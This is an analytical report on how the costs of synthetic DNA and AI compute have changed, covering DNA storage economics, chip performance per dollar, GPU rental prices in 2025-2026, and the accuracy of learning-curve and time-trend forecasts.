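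Makers of synthetic DNA can grow only if customers test more designs. When the price per base halves, customers must order twice as many bases to keep revenue steady. In 2022, Carlson's impression was that orders had grown about as fast as prices had fallen, leaving the industry's revenue roughly flat over ten years. A market survey for GenScript put worldwide gene sales at only $137 million in 2014, with four or five companies competing for them, which leaves little money for developing a new method.

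Lower prices could still attract new kinds of customer. Researchers were spending about $3 billion a year on cloning, which means cutting and joining existing DNA by hand. By 2016, people in the industry had been telling Carlson for a decade that this work would move to synthetic DNA once the price fell far enough. But delivery often took weeks or months, which could cost a laboratory more in idle staff than it saved on DNA. Cheaper synthesis also does not reduce the cost of inserting the DNA and testing the result, which accounts for most of the cost of engineering an organism.

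This argument explains why the industry stayed small better than it explains when the fall in prices slowed, because cells copied DNA just as freely between 1999 and 2007, when gene prices were falling by 39% a year. The narrowing gap between gene and oligo prices fits the timing better, as does the fact that nobody had replaced the existing chemistry. Strong demand is not enough to keep costs falling quickly. Every new patient or sample needs its own sequencing, and Carlson describes that business as booming, yet sequencing costs have also fallen slowly since 2015.

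The claim of flat revenue is also open to doubt. SNIA cites a market-research figure of about $7.7 billion a year for synthetic DNA, about 20 times the combined sales of oligos and genes in GenScript's survey. The two figures probably cover different things, because market-research reports often include equipment and chemicals. Carlson distrusts such reports but has no better source for recent years.

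### Data storage as the possible exception

Carlson thinks storing computer files in DNA could break the pattern. A storage company would convert a file into a sequence of bases, synthesise the DNA, and sequence it when someone wanted the file back. Every new file would need new DNA, so sales of synthetic DNA would grow with sales of storage, as transistor sales grow with sales of the devices that use them.

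The DNA synthesis industry is far from the scale that data storage would need. Carlson's 2024 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, which StatNano (2024) republished, put world output at no more than about 10 trillion bases a year. At one bit per base, the usual density in practice, storing one terabyte would use most of a year's output. A DNA drive would have to write about 2 billion bases per second to match one archival tape drive, which is several thousand times the combined output of all DNA manufacturers.

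*Directed assembly of single-stranded DNA fragments for data storage* gives a low-end estimate of $70 million for writing a terabyte with the standard chemistry. That is about $0.000009 per base, close to the bottom of Carlson's array range, so the estimate already assumes the cheapest DNA available. The price would have to halve about 19 more times to reach $100 per terabyte. The price of column oligos took eleven years to halve the last time.

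A few companies are selling storage anyway. In late 2023 the French company Biomemory offered a pair of storage cards with room for one kilobyte for $1,000, according to IT Brew's *DNA storage could be the solution to future enterprise archival needs* (2024). Atlas Data Storage, which took over Twist's storage technology, launched a service in December 2025. In Live Science's *This new DNA storage system can fit 10 billion songs*, Thomas Heinis, who researches DNA storage at Imperial College London, said that synthesis was still "orders of magnitude too expensive" and that he had seen no economically viable solution. He added that Catalog, which had made similar promises, had recently gone bust.

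Demand for DNA storage thus depends on a fall in price that this demand was supposed to cause. For now, investors are providing the money. Atlas raised $155 million in its first funding round, according to StorageNewsletter's *New Company Atlas Data Storage Announces Initial Close of Seed Financing*. That is more than the world spent on synthetic genes in 2014. In its June 2025 review, SNIA expected archives to start using DNA within three to five years, although it put the writing speed of DNA at about 100 megabytes a day, against 400 megabytes a second for tape.

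Success in DNA data storage might lower gene prices less than Carlson hopes. Software can correct errors in a stored file, so a storage company can accept DNA with about one wrong base in a hundred, but a gene with that many errors would be useless.

### New methods in 2025 and 2026

Enzymatic synthesis now offers a replacement for the chemistry that Carlson blamed in 2014. An enzyme adds bases to a DNA strand in salty water, without the toxic solvents of the standard method. Ansa Biotechnologies attaches each base to its own copy of the enzyme, which blocks further additions until the machine cuts it off, so only one base joins per round.

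Customers can already buy DNA made with Ansa's new chemistry. In January 2026, Integrated DNA Technologies, one of the largest suppliers of oligos, agreed to sell Ansa's DNA in lengths of 100 to 50,000 base pairs (University of Iowa Research Park, 2026). Ansa's own prices start at $0.13 per base pair (BriefGlance, *Ansa Bio's 'On-Time or Free' Guarantee Shakes Up DNA Synthesis Market*, 2026), nearly twice the lowest price that BioBricks found. The company competes mainly on long and difficult sequences. So far, the new chemistry has not brought anything like the collapse in cost that followed sequencing's change of method.

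The old chemistry has also improved. According to the journal column *Article Watch*, Yin and colleagues used it in 2025 to make a single strand of 1,728 bases by growing the strands on smooth glass beads instead of porous ones.

The largest price cuts came from Elegen, a Californian company that copies its DNA without using cells. In March 2025, it lowered its prices by 25%, to as little as $0.15 per base pair (Elegen, 2025). In January 2026, it announced a further cut to $0.07, which it credited to a new synthesiser. DNA in plasmids, the small rings that bacteria carry, starts at $0.12.

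These are list prices from a private company, and they do not show what the DNA costs to make. BioBricks did not include Elegen in its August survey, but the cheapest sellers it found were Twist, at the same $0.07, and Quintara Biosciences, at $0.08. Elegen's price cut may still matter to buyers, because the company says it now sells copies of a single verified molecule at the price of unsorted fragments.

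The best experimental evidence of progress concerns assembly. *Construction of complex and diverse DNA sequences using DNA three-way junctions* (Robinson, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Sidewinder. Older methods join pieces of DNA using sequences that remain in the finished gene, so designers cannot choose those sequences freely. Sidewinder adds a tail to each piece that works as a barcode. Matching barcodes bring the right neighbours together, an enzyme seals the joint, and the laboratory then removes the barcodes.

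The team joined 40 pieces in one reaction, and all 589 of the assembled molecules they sequenced had the pieces in the right order. With a standard method, they found no correct molecule among more than 5,000 readings of a 20-piece assembly. In a larger experiment, Sidewinder made about one wrong connection in a million.

The team's oligos still had about one error in every 877 bases, and 41% of the finished genes, each about 700 bases long, were perfect. At the same error rate, about one gene in ten would be perfect at a length of 2,000 bases, and one in 300 at 5,000.

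These experiments measured accuracy rather than cost and used individually made oligos. Robinson and colleagues expected large savings from array mixtures but said the method needed more engineering first. Within months, Genyro, which holds the exclusive licence, reported building 320 different molecules from one such mixture, with one wrong connection in ten million, according to SynBioBeta's *Genyro's Sidewinder Assembles 320 DNA Molecules in Parallel* (2026). Cheap array oligos would lower the cost of materials, but they contain more incomplete strands, so a manufacturer might spend part of the saving on finding a correct copy.

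## How the price of AI compute has moved

No agency has kept a cost record for AI compute like the one NHGRI kept for genomes. Chip makers do not publish their production costs, and the largest sales are private, so researchers work from specifications, reported sale prices and rental quotes. Their series all show compute becoming much cheaper between 2006 and 2025, but at different rates. In 2026, the rent on existing chips rose.

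### What a dollar of chips bought

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips that do most AI work. In 2022, Epoch AI gathered data on 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. The computing speed a dollar bought had doubled every 2.46 years, slightly slower than Moore's law. It doubled every 2.07 years among the 26 GPUs that AI researchers typically used, and every 2.95 years among the most powerful GPUs.

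Epoch AI has since looked at what buyers spend, as well as what is on sale. It estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Each unit of performance cost 1/1.49, or 67%, of what it did a year earlier, so the cost fell by 33% a year, with a 90% interval of 26% to 40%.

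For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of all the AI chips sold and divides it by the total buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. This weights each chip model by how much buyers spent on it, whereas the 2022 study weighted all models equally, regardless of sales. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered almost six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, but it barely moved the average because it accounted for less than 3% of spending.

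Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. Average performance per dollar in these data moves mainly when buyers switch to a newer chip, because Epoch AI holds each chip at one price throughout, except the H100, which it lowers from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Nvidia's Blackwell generation accounted for none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024 and 79% in the last quarter of 2025.

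By then most of the switch was over. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply that the average rose only about 2% between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Growth between the first and last quarters of the series averaged 40% a year, nine percentage points below the fitted trend. That is still inside the interval, but the twelve quarters include only one change of chip generation, so they are weak evidence about the next one.

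Export policy also lowered average performance per dollar. Nvidia made the H20, a slowed-down chip, to sell in China under US export rules, and it delivered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. In early 2025 it accounted for about a tenth of spending. Without it, the average that quarter would have been about 9% higher, even with chip prices unchanged.

Quarterly spending rose from $3.8 billion to $60 billion over the three years, so either a learning-curve model or a time-trend model could explain the gain.

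### Number formats, peak speeds and whose price

The table converts the main purchase-price series to the same two units.

| What the series covers | Period | Rise in performance per dollar, per year | Fall in cost per unit of speed, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPU models, 32-bit arithmetic, all models weighted equally | 2006 to 2021 | 33% | 25% |
| Data-centre GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | V100 to B200 chips, about 2017 to 2024 | 43% | 30% |
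| Data-centre GPUs, coarsest arithmetic each chip supports | as above | 69% | 41% |
| AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 2023 to 2025 | 49% | 33% |

The two middle rows come from *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), in which Zheng, Wang and colleagues studied when regenerating an AI-made image will become cheaper than storing it on disk. They fitted Epoch AI's data on data-centre GPUs twice, changing only the number format.

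A computer stores each number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits. Arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits is less precise, but it needs less circuitry and moves less data, so a chip can do more of it per second. Recent GPUs support 8-bit or even 4-bit formats that older ones lacked, and each new format sharply cuts the price of an operation. Over five years, a cost of $100 drops to $17 if it falls 30% a year, and to $7 if it falls 41% a year.

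Neither rate suits every purpose. A trained model can often run on low-precision numbers, but training usually needs higher precision for at least some steps. The 2022 study used 32-bit arithmetic, which AI developers had already largely abandoned, and one of its researchers later wrote that this had made progress look slower than it was. Epoch AI's newer series weights each operation by its length in bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. This removes most of the advantage a chip would get just by switching to shorter numbers.

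The fitted rates also depend on which chips are in the data. Zheng and colleagues quote a price of $92 per trillion 16-bit operations per second for Nvidia's V100 and $16 for its B200, which came out about seven years later. Those two prices alone imply a fall of 22% a year, slower than the 30% that the paper fits to the whole set of chips and uses in its forecasts.

All of these series use peak speed, the figure on a chip's specification sheet. Real programs run slower because processors wait for data from memory or from other chips. How much slower depends on the software, the model's design and the network. If peak speed grows faster than memory or network speed, the series overstate how much cheaper useful work has become. Epoch AI warns that the performance a buyer gets per dollar on a given task can differ substantially from the calculated figure.

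How to measure price is as debatable as how to measure speed. For the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, Epoch AI uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. For Nvidia's chips, it uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. By these measures, Google's TPU v6e gave 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025.

Most of the gap may be Nvidia's profit. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Bloomberg, in Fortune, 2026) reports that Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, so a product it sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. At production cost, the GB300 would offer four times as much performance per dollar as at its sale price and would beat the TPU. The comparison is rough, because the margin covers all of Nvidia's products and Google's procurement cost includes its partner's profit. But it shows that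 a developer with its own chips and one that buys from Nvidia can face quite different compute costs in the same year.

Including the in-house chips at cost raises the level of Epoch AI's average performance per dollar more than its growth. Between the first and last quarters, performance per dollar grew 46% a year for the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately and 40% a year for all chips together.

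### When smaller transistors stopped being much cheaper

For decades, as transistors shrank, more of them fitted on a chip, and each one switched faster and used less power. In the mid-2000s the power saving largely ran out. Engineers had been lowering the voltage with each shrink, but below a certain voltage transistors leak current even when they are off, so chips began to overheat. Clock speeds, which had climbed steeply, levelled off at a few billion cycles a second and have risen little since. Designers turned to running many operations in parallel, which GPUs were built to do.

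Moore's law continued after this break because chip makers kept fitting more transistors on each chip. The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing a silicon wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. As long as each new generation of wafers cost only slightly more and held about twice as many transistors, the cost per transistor roughly halved.

From about 2012, wafer prices rose sharply because finer patterns need more processing steps and more expensive machines. If a new process fits 60% more transistors on a wafer but the wafer costs 50% more, the cost per transistor falls by only 6%. Industry estimates of the cost per transistor since 2012 range from no fall to a slow, continued fall, and chipmakers do not publish figures that would settle the matter.

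According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 of 2016, in 2025 dollars, and is about 200 times as fast, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. By Nvidia's specifications, the P100 has 15.3 billion transistors and the GB300's GPU has 208 billion, or 13.6 times as many. Transistors per dollar therefore rose only roughly 2.5-fold in nine years, or 11% a year. The other factor of about 15 came from doing more arithmetic per transistor.

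The price of a GPU also includes its memory and Nvidia's profit, both of which have grown since 2016, so the cost of transistors alone may have fallen faster than this. Even if it had fallen twice as far, cheaper transistors would account for a fivefold gain out of the 37-fold total.

Much of the rest probably came from specialisation. The P100 was a general-purpose design, while later GPUs have dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks. Newer chips also draw more power. Going by the energy figures in Zheng and colleagues' paper, a B200 uses about a kilowatt at full speed, compared with 300 watts for a P100, but needs only about a thirtieth as much energy for each 16-bit operation.

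The table above shows no slowdown in the fall of compute prices after 2021, because chip designers found other savings large enough to offset the break in transistor costs. Those savings have limits, since a chip can't give more than all of its area to matrix arithmetic and a number can't have fewer than one bit. Like the switch to parallel sequencing, these gains can happen only once.

### How rents turned upward in 2026

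Many AI developers rent chips by the hour instead of buying them. Rental prices react to shortages within weeks, but purchase-price series like Epoch AI's cannot show these changes if they use one fixed price for each chip.

The longest public price record covers the H100. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, surveys more than 100 cloud companies and customers each month and reports the range that covers the middle half of the prices they agree on. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. The midpoint of the range fell from $3.05 to $1.70, or about 21% a year.

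The midpoint rose to $2.35 by March 2026, an increase of almost 40% in five months, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Most observers had expected the price to keep falling because Blackwell chips offered cheaper compute. The increase returned the midpoint to its level in the second quarter of 2024, reversing well over a year of decline. In April it reached $2.40, almost 60% above the roughly $1.51 that the trend up to October would have predicted.

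The prices that cloud companies post online barely reflected this rise. SemiAnalysis also publishes an hourly index based mainly on posted prices, which was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. Providers seldom change their prices for on-demand chips, which customers can rent without a contract, so when demand jumps, the chips sell out before the price rises. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April. A posted price is a poor guide to the cost of compute when nobody can rent at that price, so the one-year contract series is the best public evidence for these months.

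Evidence for later in the year is patchier. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported for the South Korean site iNews24 that an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on Ornn, a compute trading platform, on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed rentals with the median of 36 advertised prices and found that the advertised median was 29% higher.

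| Date | Kind of price | H100, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contracts, survey midpoint | $1.70 |
| October 2025 | Index of mainly posted prices | $2.84 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts, survey midpoint | $2.35 |
| March 2026 | Index of mainly posted prices | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | One-year contracts, survey midpoint | $2.40 |
| 7 September 2026 | Hourly cloud rental on Ornn | $3.28 |
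| 16 October 2026 | Completed rentals | $2.74 |
| 12 to 18 October 2026 | Advertised on-demand rentals, median | $3.53 |

The kind of price changes from row to row, so the column is not a single series. This is most of the reason the price appears to double in a year and then fall by a sixth in six weeks. EconoTimes does not name the providers of its data, and it cautions that its two measures use different data and periods. Its index of completed rentals had risen by 4.6% in 30 days, which puts it at about $2.62 in mid-September, nine days after Ornn's $3.28. Either the price dropped by a fifth or the two sources measure different things. Both are possible, because Ornn's own price had moved between the mid-$2 range and above $3 within the month.

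Two comparisons are sound because each uses a single source. Prices for one-year contracts rose by about 40% between October 2025 and April 2026, and prices for completed rentals were still rising slightly over the month to mid-October.

Renters could not escape the rise by moving to newer chips, either. On the same day in September, Ornn's price for a B200 was $6.75, about twice the H100's. The B200 does 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so renting the same speed cost only about 10% less. At Epoch AI's purchase prices, chips of the B200's generation deliver about 1.75 times the H100's performance per dollar. In a shortage, most of the benefit of a better chip seems to go to its owner.

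### Demand, memory and margins

The simplest cause of the rise was demand. SemiAnalysis pointed to image and video generation and to AI agents, which call a model repeatedly to carry out long tasks. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about three months. Large AI companies also renewed their H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market. Some customers renewed at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

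Rising memory prices made the shortage worse. An AI chip needs a large amount of fast memory, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's supply. According to SemiAnalysis, in early 2026 contract prices for two common types of memory were on course to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies could no longer expect a decent return and delayed or dropped new data centres, so chips that would have eased the shortage did not reach the market.

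SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it has a commercial interest in this market. Its forecast that rents were more likely to rise than fall suited the cloud companies among its customers. But Ornn's prices also rose.

Bloomberg reported on 22 August 2026, in a story Fortune carried, that contract manufacturers of servers containing Nvidia chips had notified large customers such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle of price rises. The notices came from the manufacturers, not Nvidia. The rise was above 15% "in many cases" and depends on the generation of chip and the amount of memory. It applies to systems that ship early in 2027, including the Grace Blackwell line and its successor, Vera Rubin. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Nvidia did not respond to its requests for comment. Broader reports that Nvidia's server prices will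 rise by more than 15% for 2027 go back to this story.

A 15% rise is large for one year, but it would cancel only about four months of progress at the long-term trend of 49% more performance per dollar each year. The rise would not appear in Epoch AI's current series, which ends in 2025 and covers the price of the chip module rather than the whole server.

Nvidia's margin gives it room to absorb quite a lot of extra memory cost, though Bloomberg's reporters read the increase as a sign that memory makers now have more bargaining power, because even Nvidia could not hold its prices. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, a $5 rise in the cost of its memory would cut the margin from 75% to 70% at an unchanged price. To keep the margin at 75%, Nvidia would have to charge $20 more, or $4 for each extra dollar of memory cost.

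It is unknown how much of the 15% came about this way, because the server builders buy parts and add their own margins. Customers lack a cheap alternative. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are all developing chips, but they still depend on Nvidia for their data centres, and their own chips need memory from the same three suppliers.

As with Illumina, a wider margin could raise the price only once. If Nvidia's margin rose from 75% to 80%, the $100 chip would sell for $125. Competition could lower the price by more. If it cut the margin from 75% to 50%, the price would halve without any improvement in the chip.

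### What fell in November

By late 2026, new supply was reaching the market. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites SemiAnalysis data showing that contract prices for the B300 and GB300, Nvidia's top Blackwell chips, fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths.

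SemiAnalysis denied that demand had weakened. For most of 2026, AI companies and the largest cloud companies had tied up nearly all new chips in contracts of up to five years, so there were few shorter deals and their prices were distorted. Then several new sources of supply appeared at once. An Nvidia programme with smaller cloud companies is adding over 600 megawatts of computing capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX, which runs the Grok AI models, is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to rent some of it out. New US export rules also put about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had rented back on the market.

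SpaceX's price cuts show how fast rents can move in a thin market. It cut the rent on small Blackwell clusters by 20% to 35%, from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, another Chinese report of SemiAnalysis research. Small customers now pay roughly the bulk price SpaceX charges Anthropic and Google. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older chip, and SpaceX began offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate.

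Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that there were now two markets. He said rents for large clusters with fast networks were still climbing steeply, and only clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips with slower connections had become cheaper. Musk had reasons to want both higher and lower prices, because SpaceX rents out large clusters and he was also trying to rent GB300s to run Grok at the time.

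Contract length affects price even more than cluster size does. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that data-centre companies earned about $40 million a year per megawatt on contracts of three to six months, over $20 million on three-year contracts, and between $9.7 million and $18.7 million on five-year contracts. Building the capacity costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year when spread over five years, so the cheapest long contracts are priced close to cost, while the shortest ones include a large scarcity premium.

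According to SemiAnalysis, AI companies dominate four- to five-year contracts and take clusters of 50 megawatts or more at a time. Developers of frontier training runs are therefore partly protected from price spikes like the one in early 2026 until their contracts end, while a start-up that needs a few hundred chips for three months pays the full increase. But a company that signs a five-year lease at the peak of a shortage will keep paying that price after rents have fallen.

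## Learning curves and time trends as forecasting models

The cost records for DNA and AI chips both contain long periods of steady decline and points where the rate changed. A forecaster can extend such a record with a time-trend model, in which cost depends on the date, or a learning-curve model, in which cost depends on cumulative production. Researchers have tried both models on dozens of technologies and found that they usually give nearly the same forecast, and that both can be wrong by a factor of two within ten years.

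### The two equations

Both models are simplest in logarithms, because when a cost falls by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm falls by a constant amount. In the equations below, *y* is the natural logarithm of unit cost, *x* is the natural logarithm of cumulative production, and the subscript *t* marks the year.

The time-trend model is:

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = *μ* + *n*ₜ

The left side is the change in log cost over one year. The drift, *μ*, is the average of those changes. A drift of −0.10 means that cost falls by about 9.5% a year. The last term, *n*ₜ, is the random departure from the average in year *t*, and the volatility, *K*, is the typical size of these departures.

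The learning-curve model is:

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = *ω*(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁) + *η*ₜ

The bracket holds the year's growth in cumulative production. The learning exponent, *ω*, converts that growth into a change in cost, and *η*ₜ is again a random departure. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^*ω*, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^*ω*. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates *ω* at −0.380 for solar modules, a learning rate of 23%.

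The learning curve goes back to Theodore Wright, who reported in 1936 that an aircraft became cheaper to make as the factory's cumulative output of that model grew. In the 1960s the Boston Consulting Group extended the idea from inputs such as labour hours to the full cost of a unit, and sold it to companies as a planning tool.

Many older studies fitted a single straight line through the whole record instead of modelling yearly changes. After an unusual year, a forecast from the fitted line returns immediately to that line, while a forecast based on yearly changes starts from the latest cost and so permanently includes past surprises. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that modelling yearly changes gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially a few years ahead.

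The second approach is also weak in that its estimated drift depends on only two data points, because the average of a run of yearly changes is the last log cost minus the first, divided by the number of years. The thin data in the final quarters of NHGRI's sequencing record therefore greatly affect its estimated recent rate of decline.

### Why the two models usually agree

Suppose cumulative production grows at a constant rate, so that *x* rises by the same amount, *r*, every year. The bracket in the learning-curve equation is then always *r*, and the equation becomes:

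*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = *ωr* + *η*ₜ

Since *ωr* is constant, this is the time-trend model with drift *μ* = *ωr*. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the result is known as Sahal's identity.

Lafond and colleagues estimated the learning exponent, the growth rate of cumulative production and the drift in cost for 51 technologies. For transistors, 38 years of data give a learning exponent of −0.849 and log growth in cumulative production of 0.582 a year, or about 79%. Multiplying the two gives a drift in log cost of −0.494 a year, close to the −0.498 measured directly from transistor costs. Either figure means a fall of about 39% a year.

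| Technology | Learning exponent *ω* | Growth of cumulative production *r* | Volatility of that growth | *ω* × *r* | Measured drift *μ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.849 | 0.582 | 0.122 | −0.494 | −0.498 |
| Solar modules | −0.380 | 0.318 | 0.133 | −0.121 | −0.121 |
| Laser diodes | −0.270 | 0.824 | 0.633 | −0.222 | −0.293 |
| Wind turbines | −0.071 | 0.357 | 0.337 | −0.025 | −0.038 |

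The match is good for transistors and solar modules and poor for laser diodes and wind turbines, where production grew in fits and starts.

If cumulative production grows by exactly *r* every year, the usual method of estimating *ω* gives *μ* divided by *r*, whatever caused the cost to fall. The transistor match therefore shows only how steadily production grew, not that production made transistors cheaper.

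Learning is a poor explanation for the falling cost of US milk. Lafond and colleagues had to use a performance measure in place of cost, and on that measure milk became 2% cheaper a year, while cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year. Attributing the whole improvement to that slow growth gives a learning exponent of −2.591. Taken literally, this means each doubling of all the milk ever produced would cut the cost by 83%, and a doubling would take about a century.

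Cumulative production often grows steadily because a bad year for output has little effect on a total that includes every earlier year. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximation in which the variance of growth in the total equals the variance of growth in output times tanh(*g*/2), where *g* is the average growth of output. If output grows by about 10% a year and typically departs from that by 10 percentage points, growth in the total departs by only about 2 points.

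### How large the errors should be

To forecast cost *τ* years ahead, a forecaster using the time-trend model takes the latest log cost and adds *τ* times the estimated drift. If the model is right, the variance of the error in log cost is:

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here *m* is the number of yearly changes from which the forecaster estimated the drift.

The first term comes from future surprises. Each year adds an independent random surprise with variance *K*², so the total variance over *τ* years is *K*²*τ*. More data cannot reduce this term, because the surprises have not happened yet.

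The second term comes from not knowing the true drift. The average of *m* yearly changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies that average by *τ*, which multiplies its variance by *τ*². This term grows faster than the first, and the two are equal when the forecast extends as many years ahead as the record goes back.

The figures for solar modules show the size of both effects. Lafond and colleagues had 41 years of prices, so *m* is 40, and they measured a volatility of 0.153. Ten years ahead, the bracket is 10 + 100/40, or 12.5, and the standard deviation of the error is 0.54. A module that costs $100 today would cost about $30 in ten years if the drift of −0.121 continued, with a range of $17 to $51 at one standard deviation either way. With only five yearly changes, the bracket would be 10 + 100/5, or 30, and the range would widen to between $13 and $69.

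Real errors are larger than this, partly because the forecaster also has to estimate the volatility, which matters when the record is short, and partly because surprises tend to come in runs, with one bad year following another. Farmer and Lafond allowed part of each year's surprise to carry over into the next. Matching the errors they observed required a carry-over of 0.63, which roughly doubles the variance. The ten-year range for the $100 solar module then becomes about $14 to $63.

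Averaging estimates from the individual cost records gave a much lower carry-over, 0.25. Part of the difference may come from breaks in trend, which the equation omits but which still add to the errors.

Technologies that improve quickly are harder to predict. Across the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied, volatility was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. A technology whose log cost falls by 0.05 a year would typically have a volatility of about 0.06, and one whose log cost falls by 0.40 a year would have about 0.32. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship.

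The learning-curve model's formula differs only in its second term, where *τ*²/*m* is multiplied by the square of future growth in cumulative production, divided by the average squared growth in the past. If growth stays constant, that ratio is 1 and the two models have the same error. If production growth doubles, the second term becomes about four times as large. Learning-curve forecasts are therefore least certain in a boom, when people most want to use them. Uneven past growth in production does, however, allow a more precise estimate of the learning exponent.

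### What happened when researchers tested the forecasts

A formula for forecast error is useful only if it matches the errors of real forecasts. Researchers check this with hindcasts, in which they fit a model to old data, forecast the following years and compare the forecasts with the actual costs.

*Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007) was an early test of learning-curve forecasts, covering 12 technologies, including solar modules, memory chips, gas turbines and the Ford Model T. Alberth fitted a learning curve to the first two data points, forecast the cost after one to six further doublings of cumulative production, then added a data point and repeated this. This gave up to 130 forecasts for one doubling ahead, and a doubling typically took two to six years.

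The forecasts were too high about as often as they were too low, but in dollars they were too low on average. If the forecast is $100 and the true cost is equally likely to be $50 or $200, the logarithmic errors cancel, but the average cost is $125. Anyone who budgets from a learning curve should therefore expect to pay more than its central forecast on average.

Some of Alberth's individual cases were less encouraging. Electricity from gas turbines became about 22% cheaper over 16 years, but forecasts two doublings ahead ranged from 18% too low to 10% too high, so the largest error was nearly as large as the improvement. For Brazilian ethanol, Alberth forecast the total extra spending needed to make the fuel as cheap as petrol. The forecast came within a factor of ten only after producers had spent about 70% of that total.

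In Alberth's study of 12 technologies, forecasts from longer records were less biased, but the spread of their logarithmic errors was about 50% wider. Alberth warned that this result depended heavily on the data sets used, and that all 12 technologies had been at least partly successful.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) made a much larger comparison. It tested six models on cost and production records for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. The models included the learning curve, the time trend, a model in which cost depends only on annual output through economies of scale, and two models that combined causes.

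The learning curve gave the best forecasts, and the time trend was nearly as good. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between models, so the technology being forecast mattered more than the choice of model. The annual-output model did worse on short-range forecasts, which suggests that accumulated experience contains information that the current year's output does not.

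Nagy and colleagues dropped the model that combined learning with a time trend from their comparison because it forecast so poorly, even though it is probably the most realistic of the six. It fitted past data well but could not separate the effects of learning and time, which had moved together.

Their own forecast shows how wide the errors are. Using data up to 2009, they predicted that residential solar electricity would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

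Farmer and Lafond tested the time-trend model alone, to see whether its errors grew as the formula predicts. They fitted the drift to six years of costs at a time and made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. With the carry-over of 0.63, the average squared error grew with the forecast horizon much as predicted. Errors shrank as they fitted the drift to longer records, up to 16 yearly changes. A further check with up to 35 changes gave similar results, although only five technologies had records that long. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than the model had forecast.

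The test has a serious limitation because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. The published errors come only from technologies that got cheaper, and a forecaster also has to allow for the chance that a technology will not. Of the 53 that remained, 39 were chemicals or metals, many of them from a book published in 1972, and only four were computer hardware.

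Lafond and colleagues then compared the learning curve and the time trend on 51 of those technologies. They left out DNA sequencing because they had no production data for it. They gave the learning curve each technology's actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know. Even with this advantage, it did only slightly better than the time trend, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. When one model overestimated a cost, the other usually overestimated it by a similar amount.

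These results conflict with a later, 2008 version of Alberth's study, which Lafond and colleagues report found the learning curve vastly better than a time trend. The larger studies deserve more weight because they cover four to five times as many technologies, and two of them got nearly the same result with different statistical methods.

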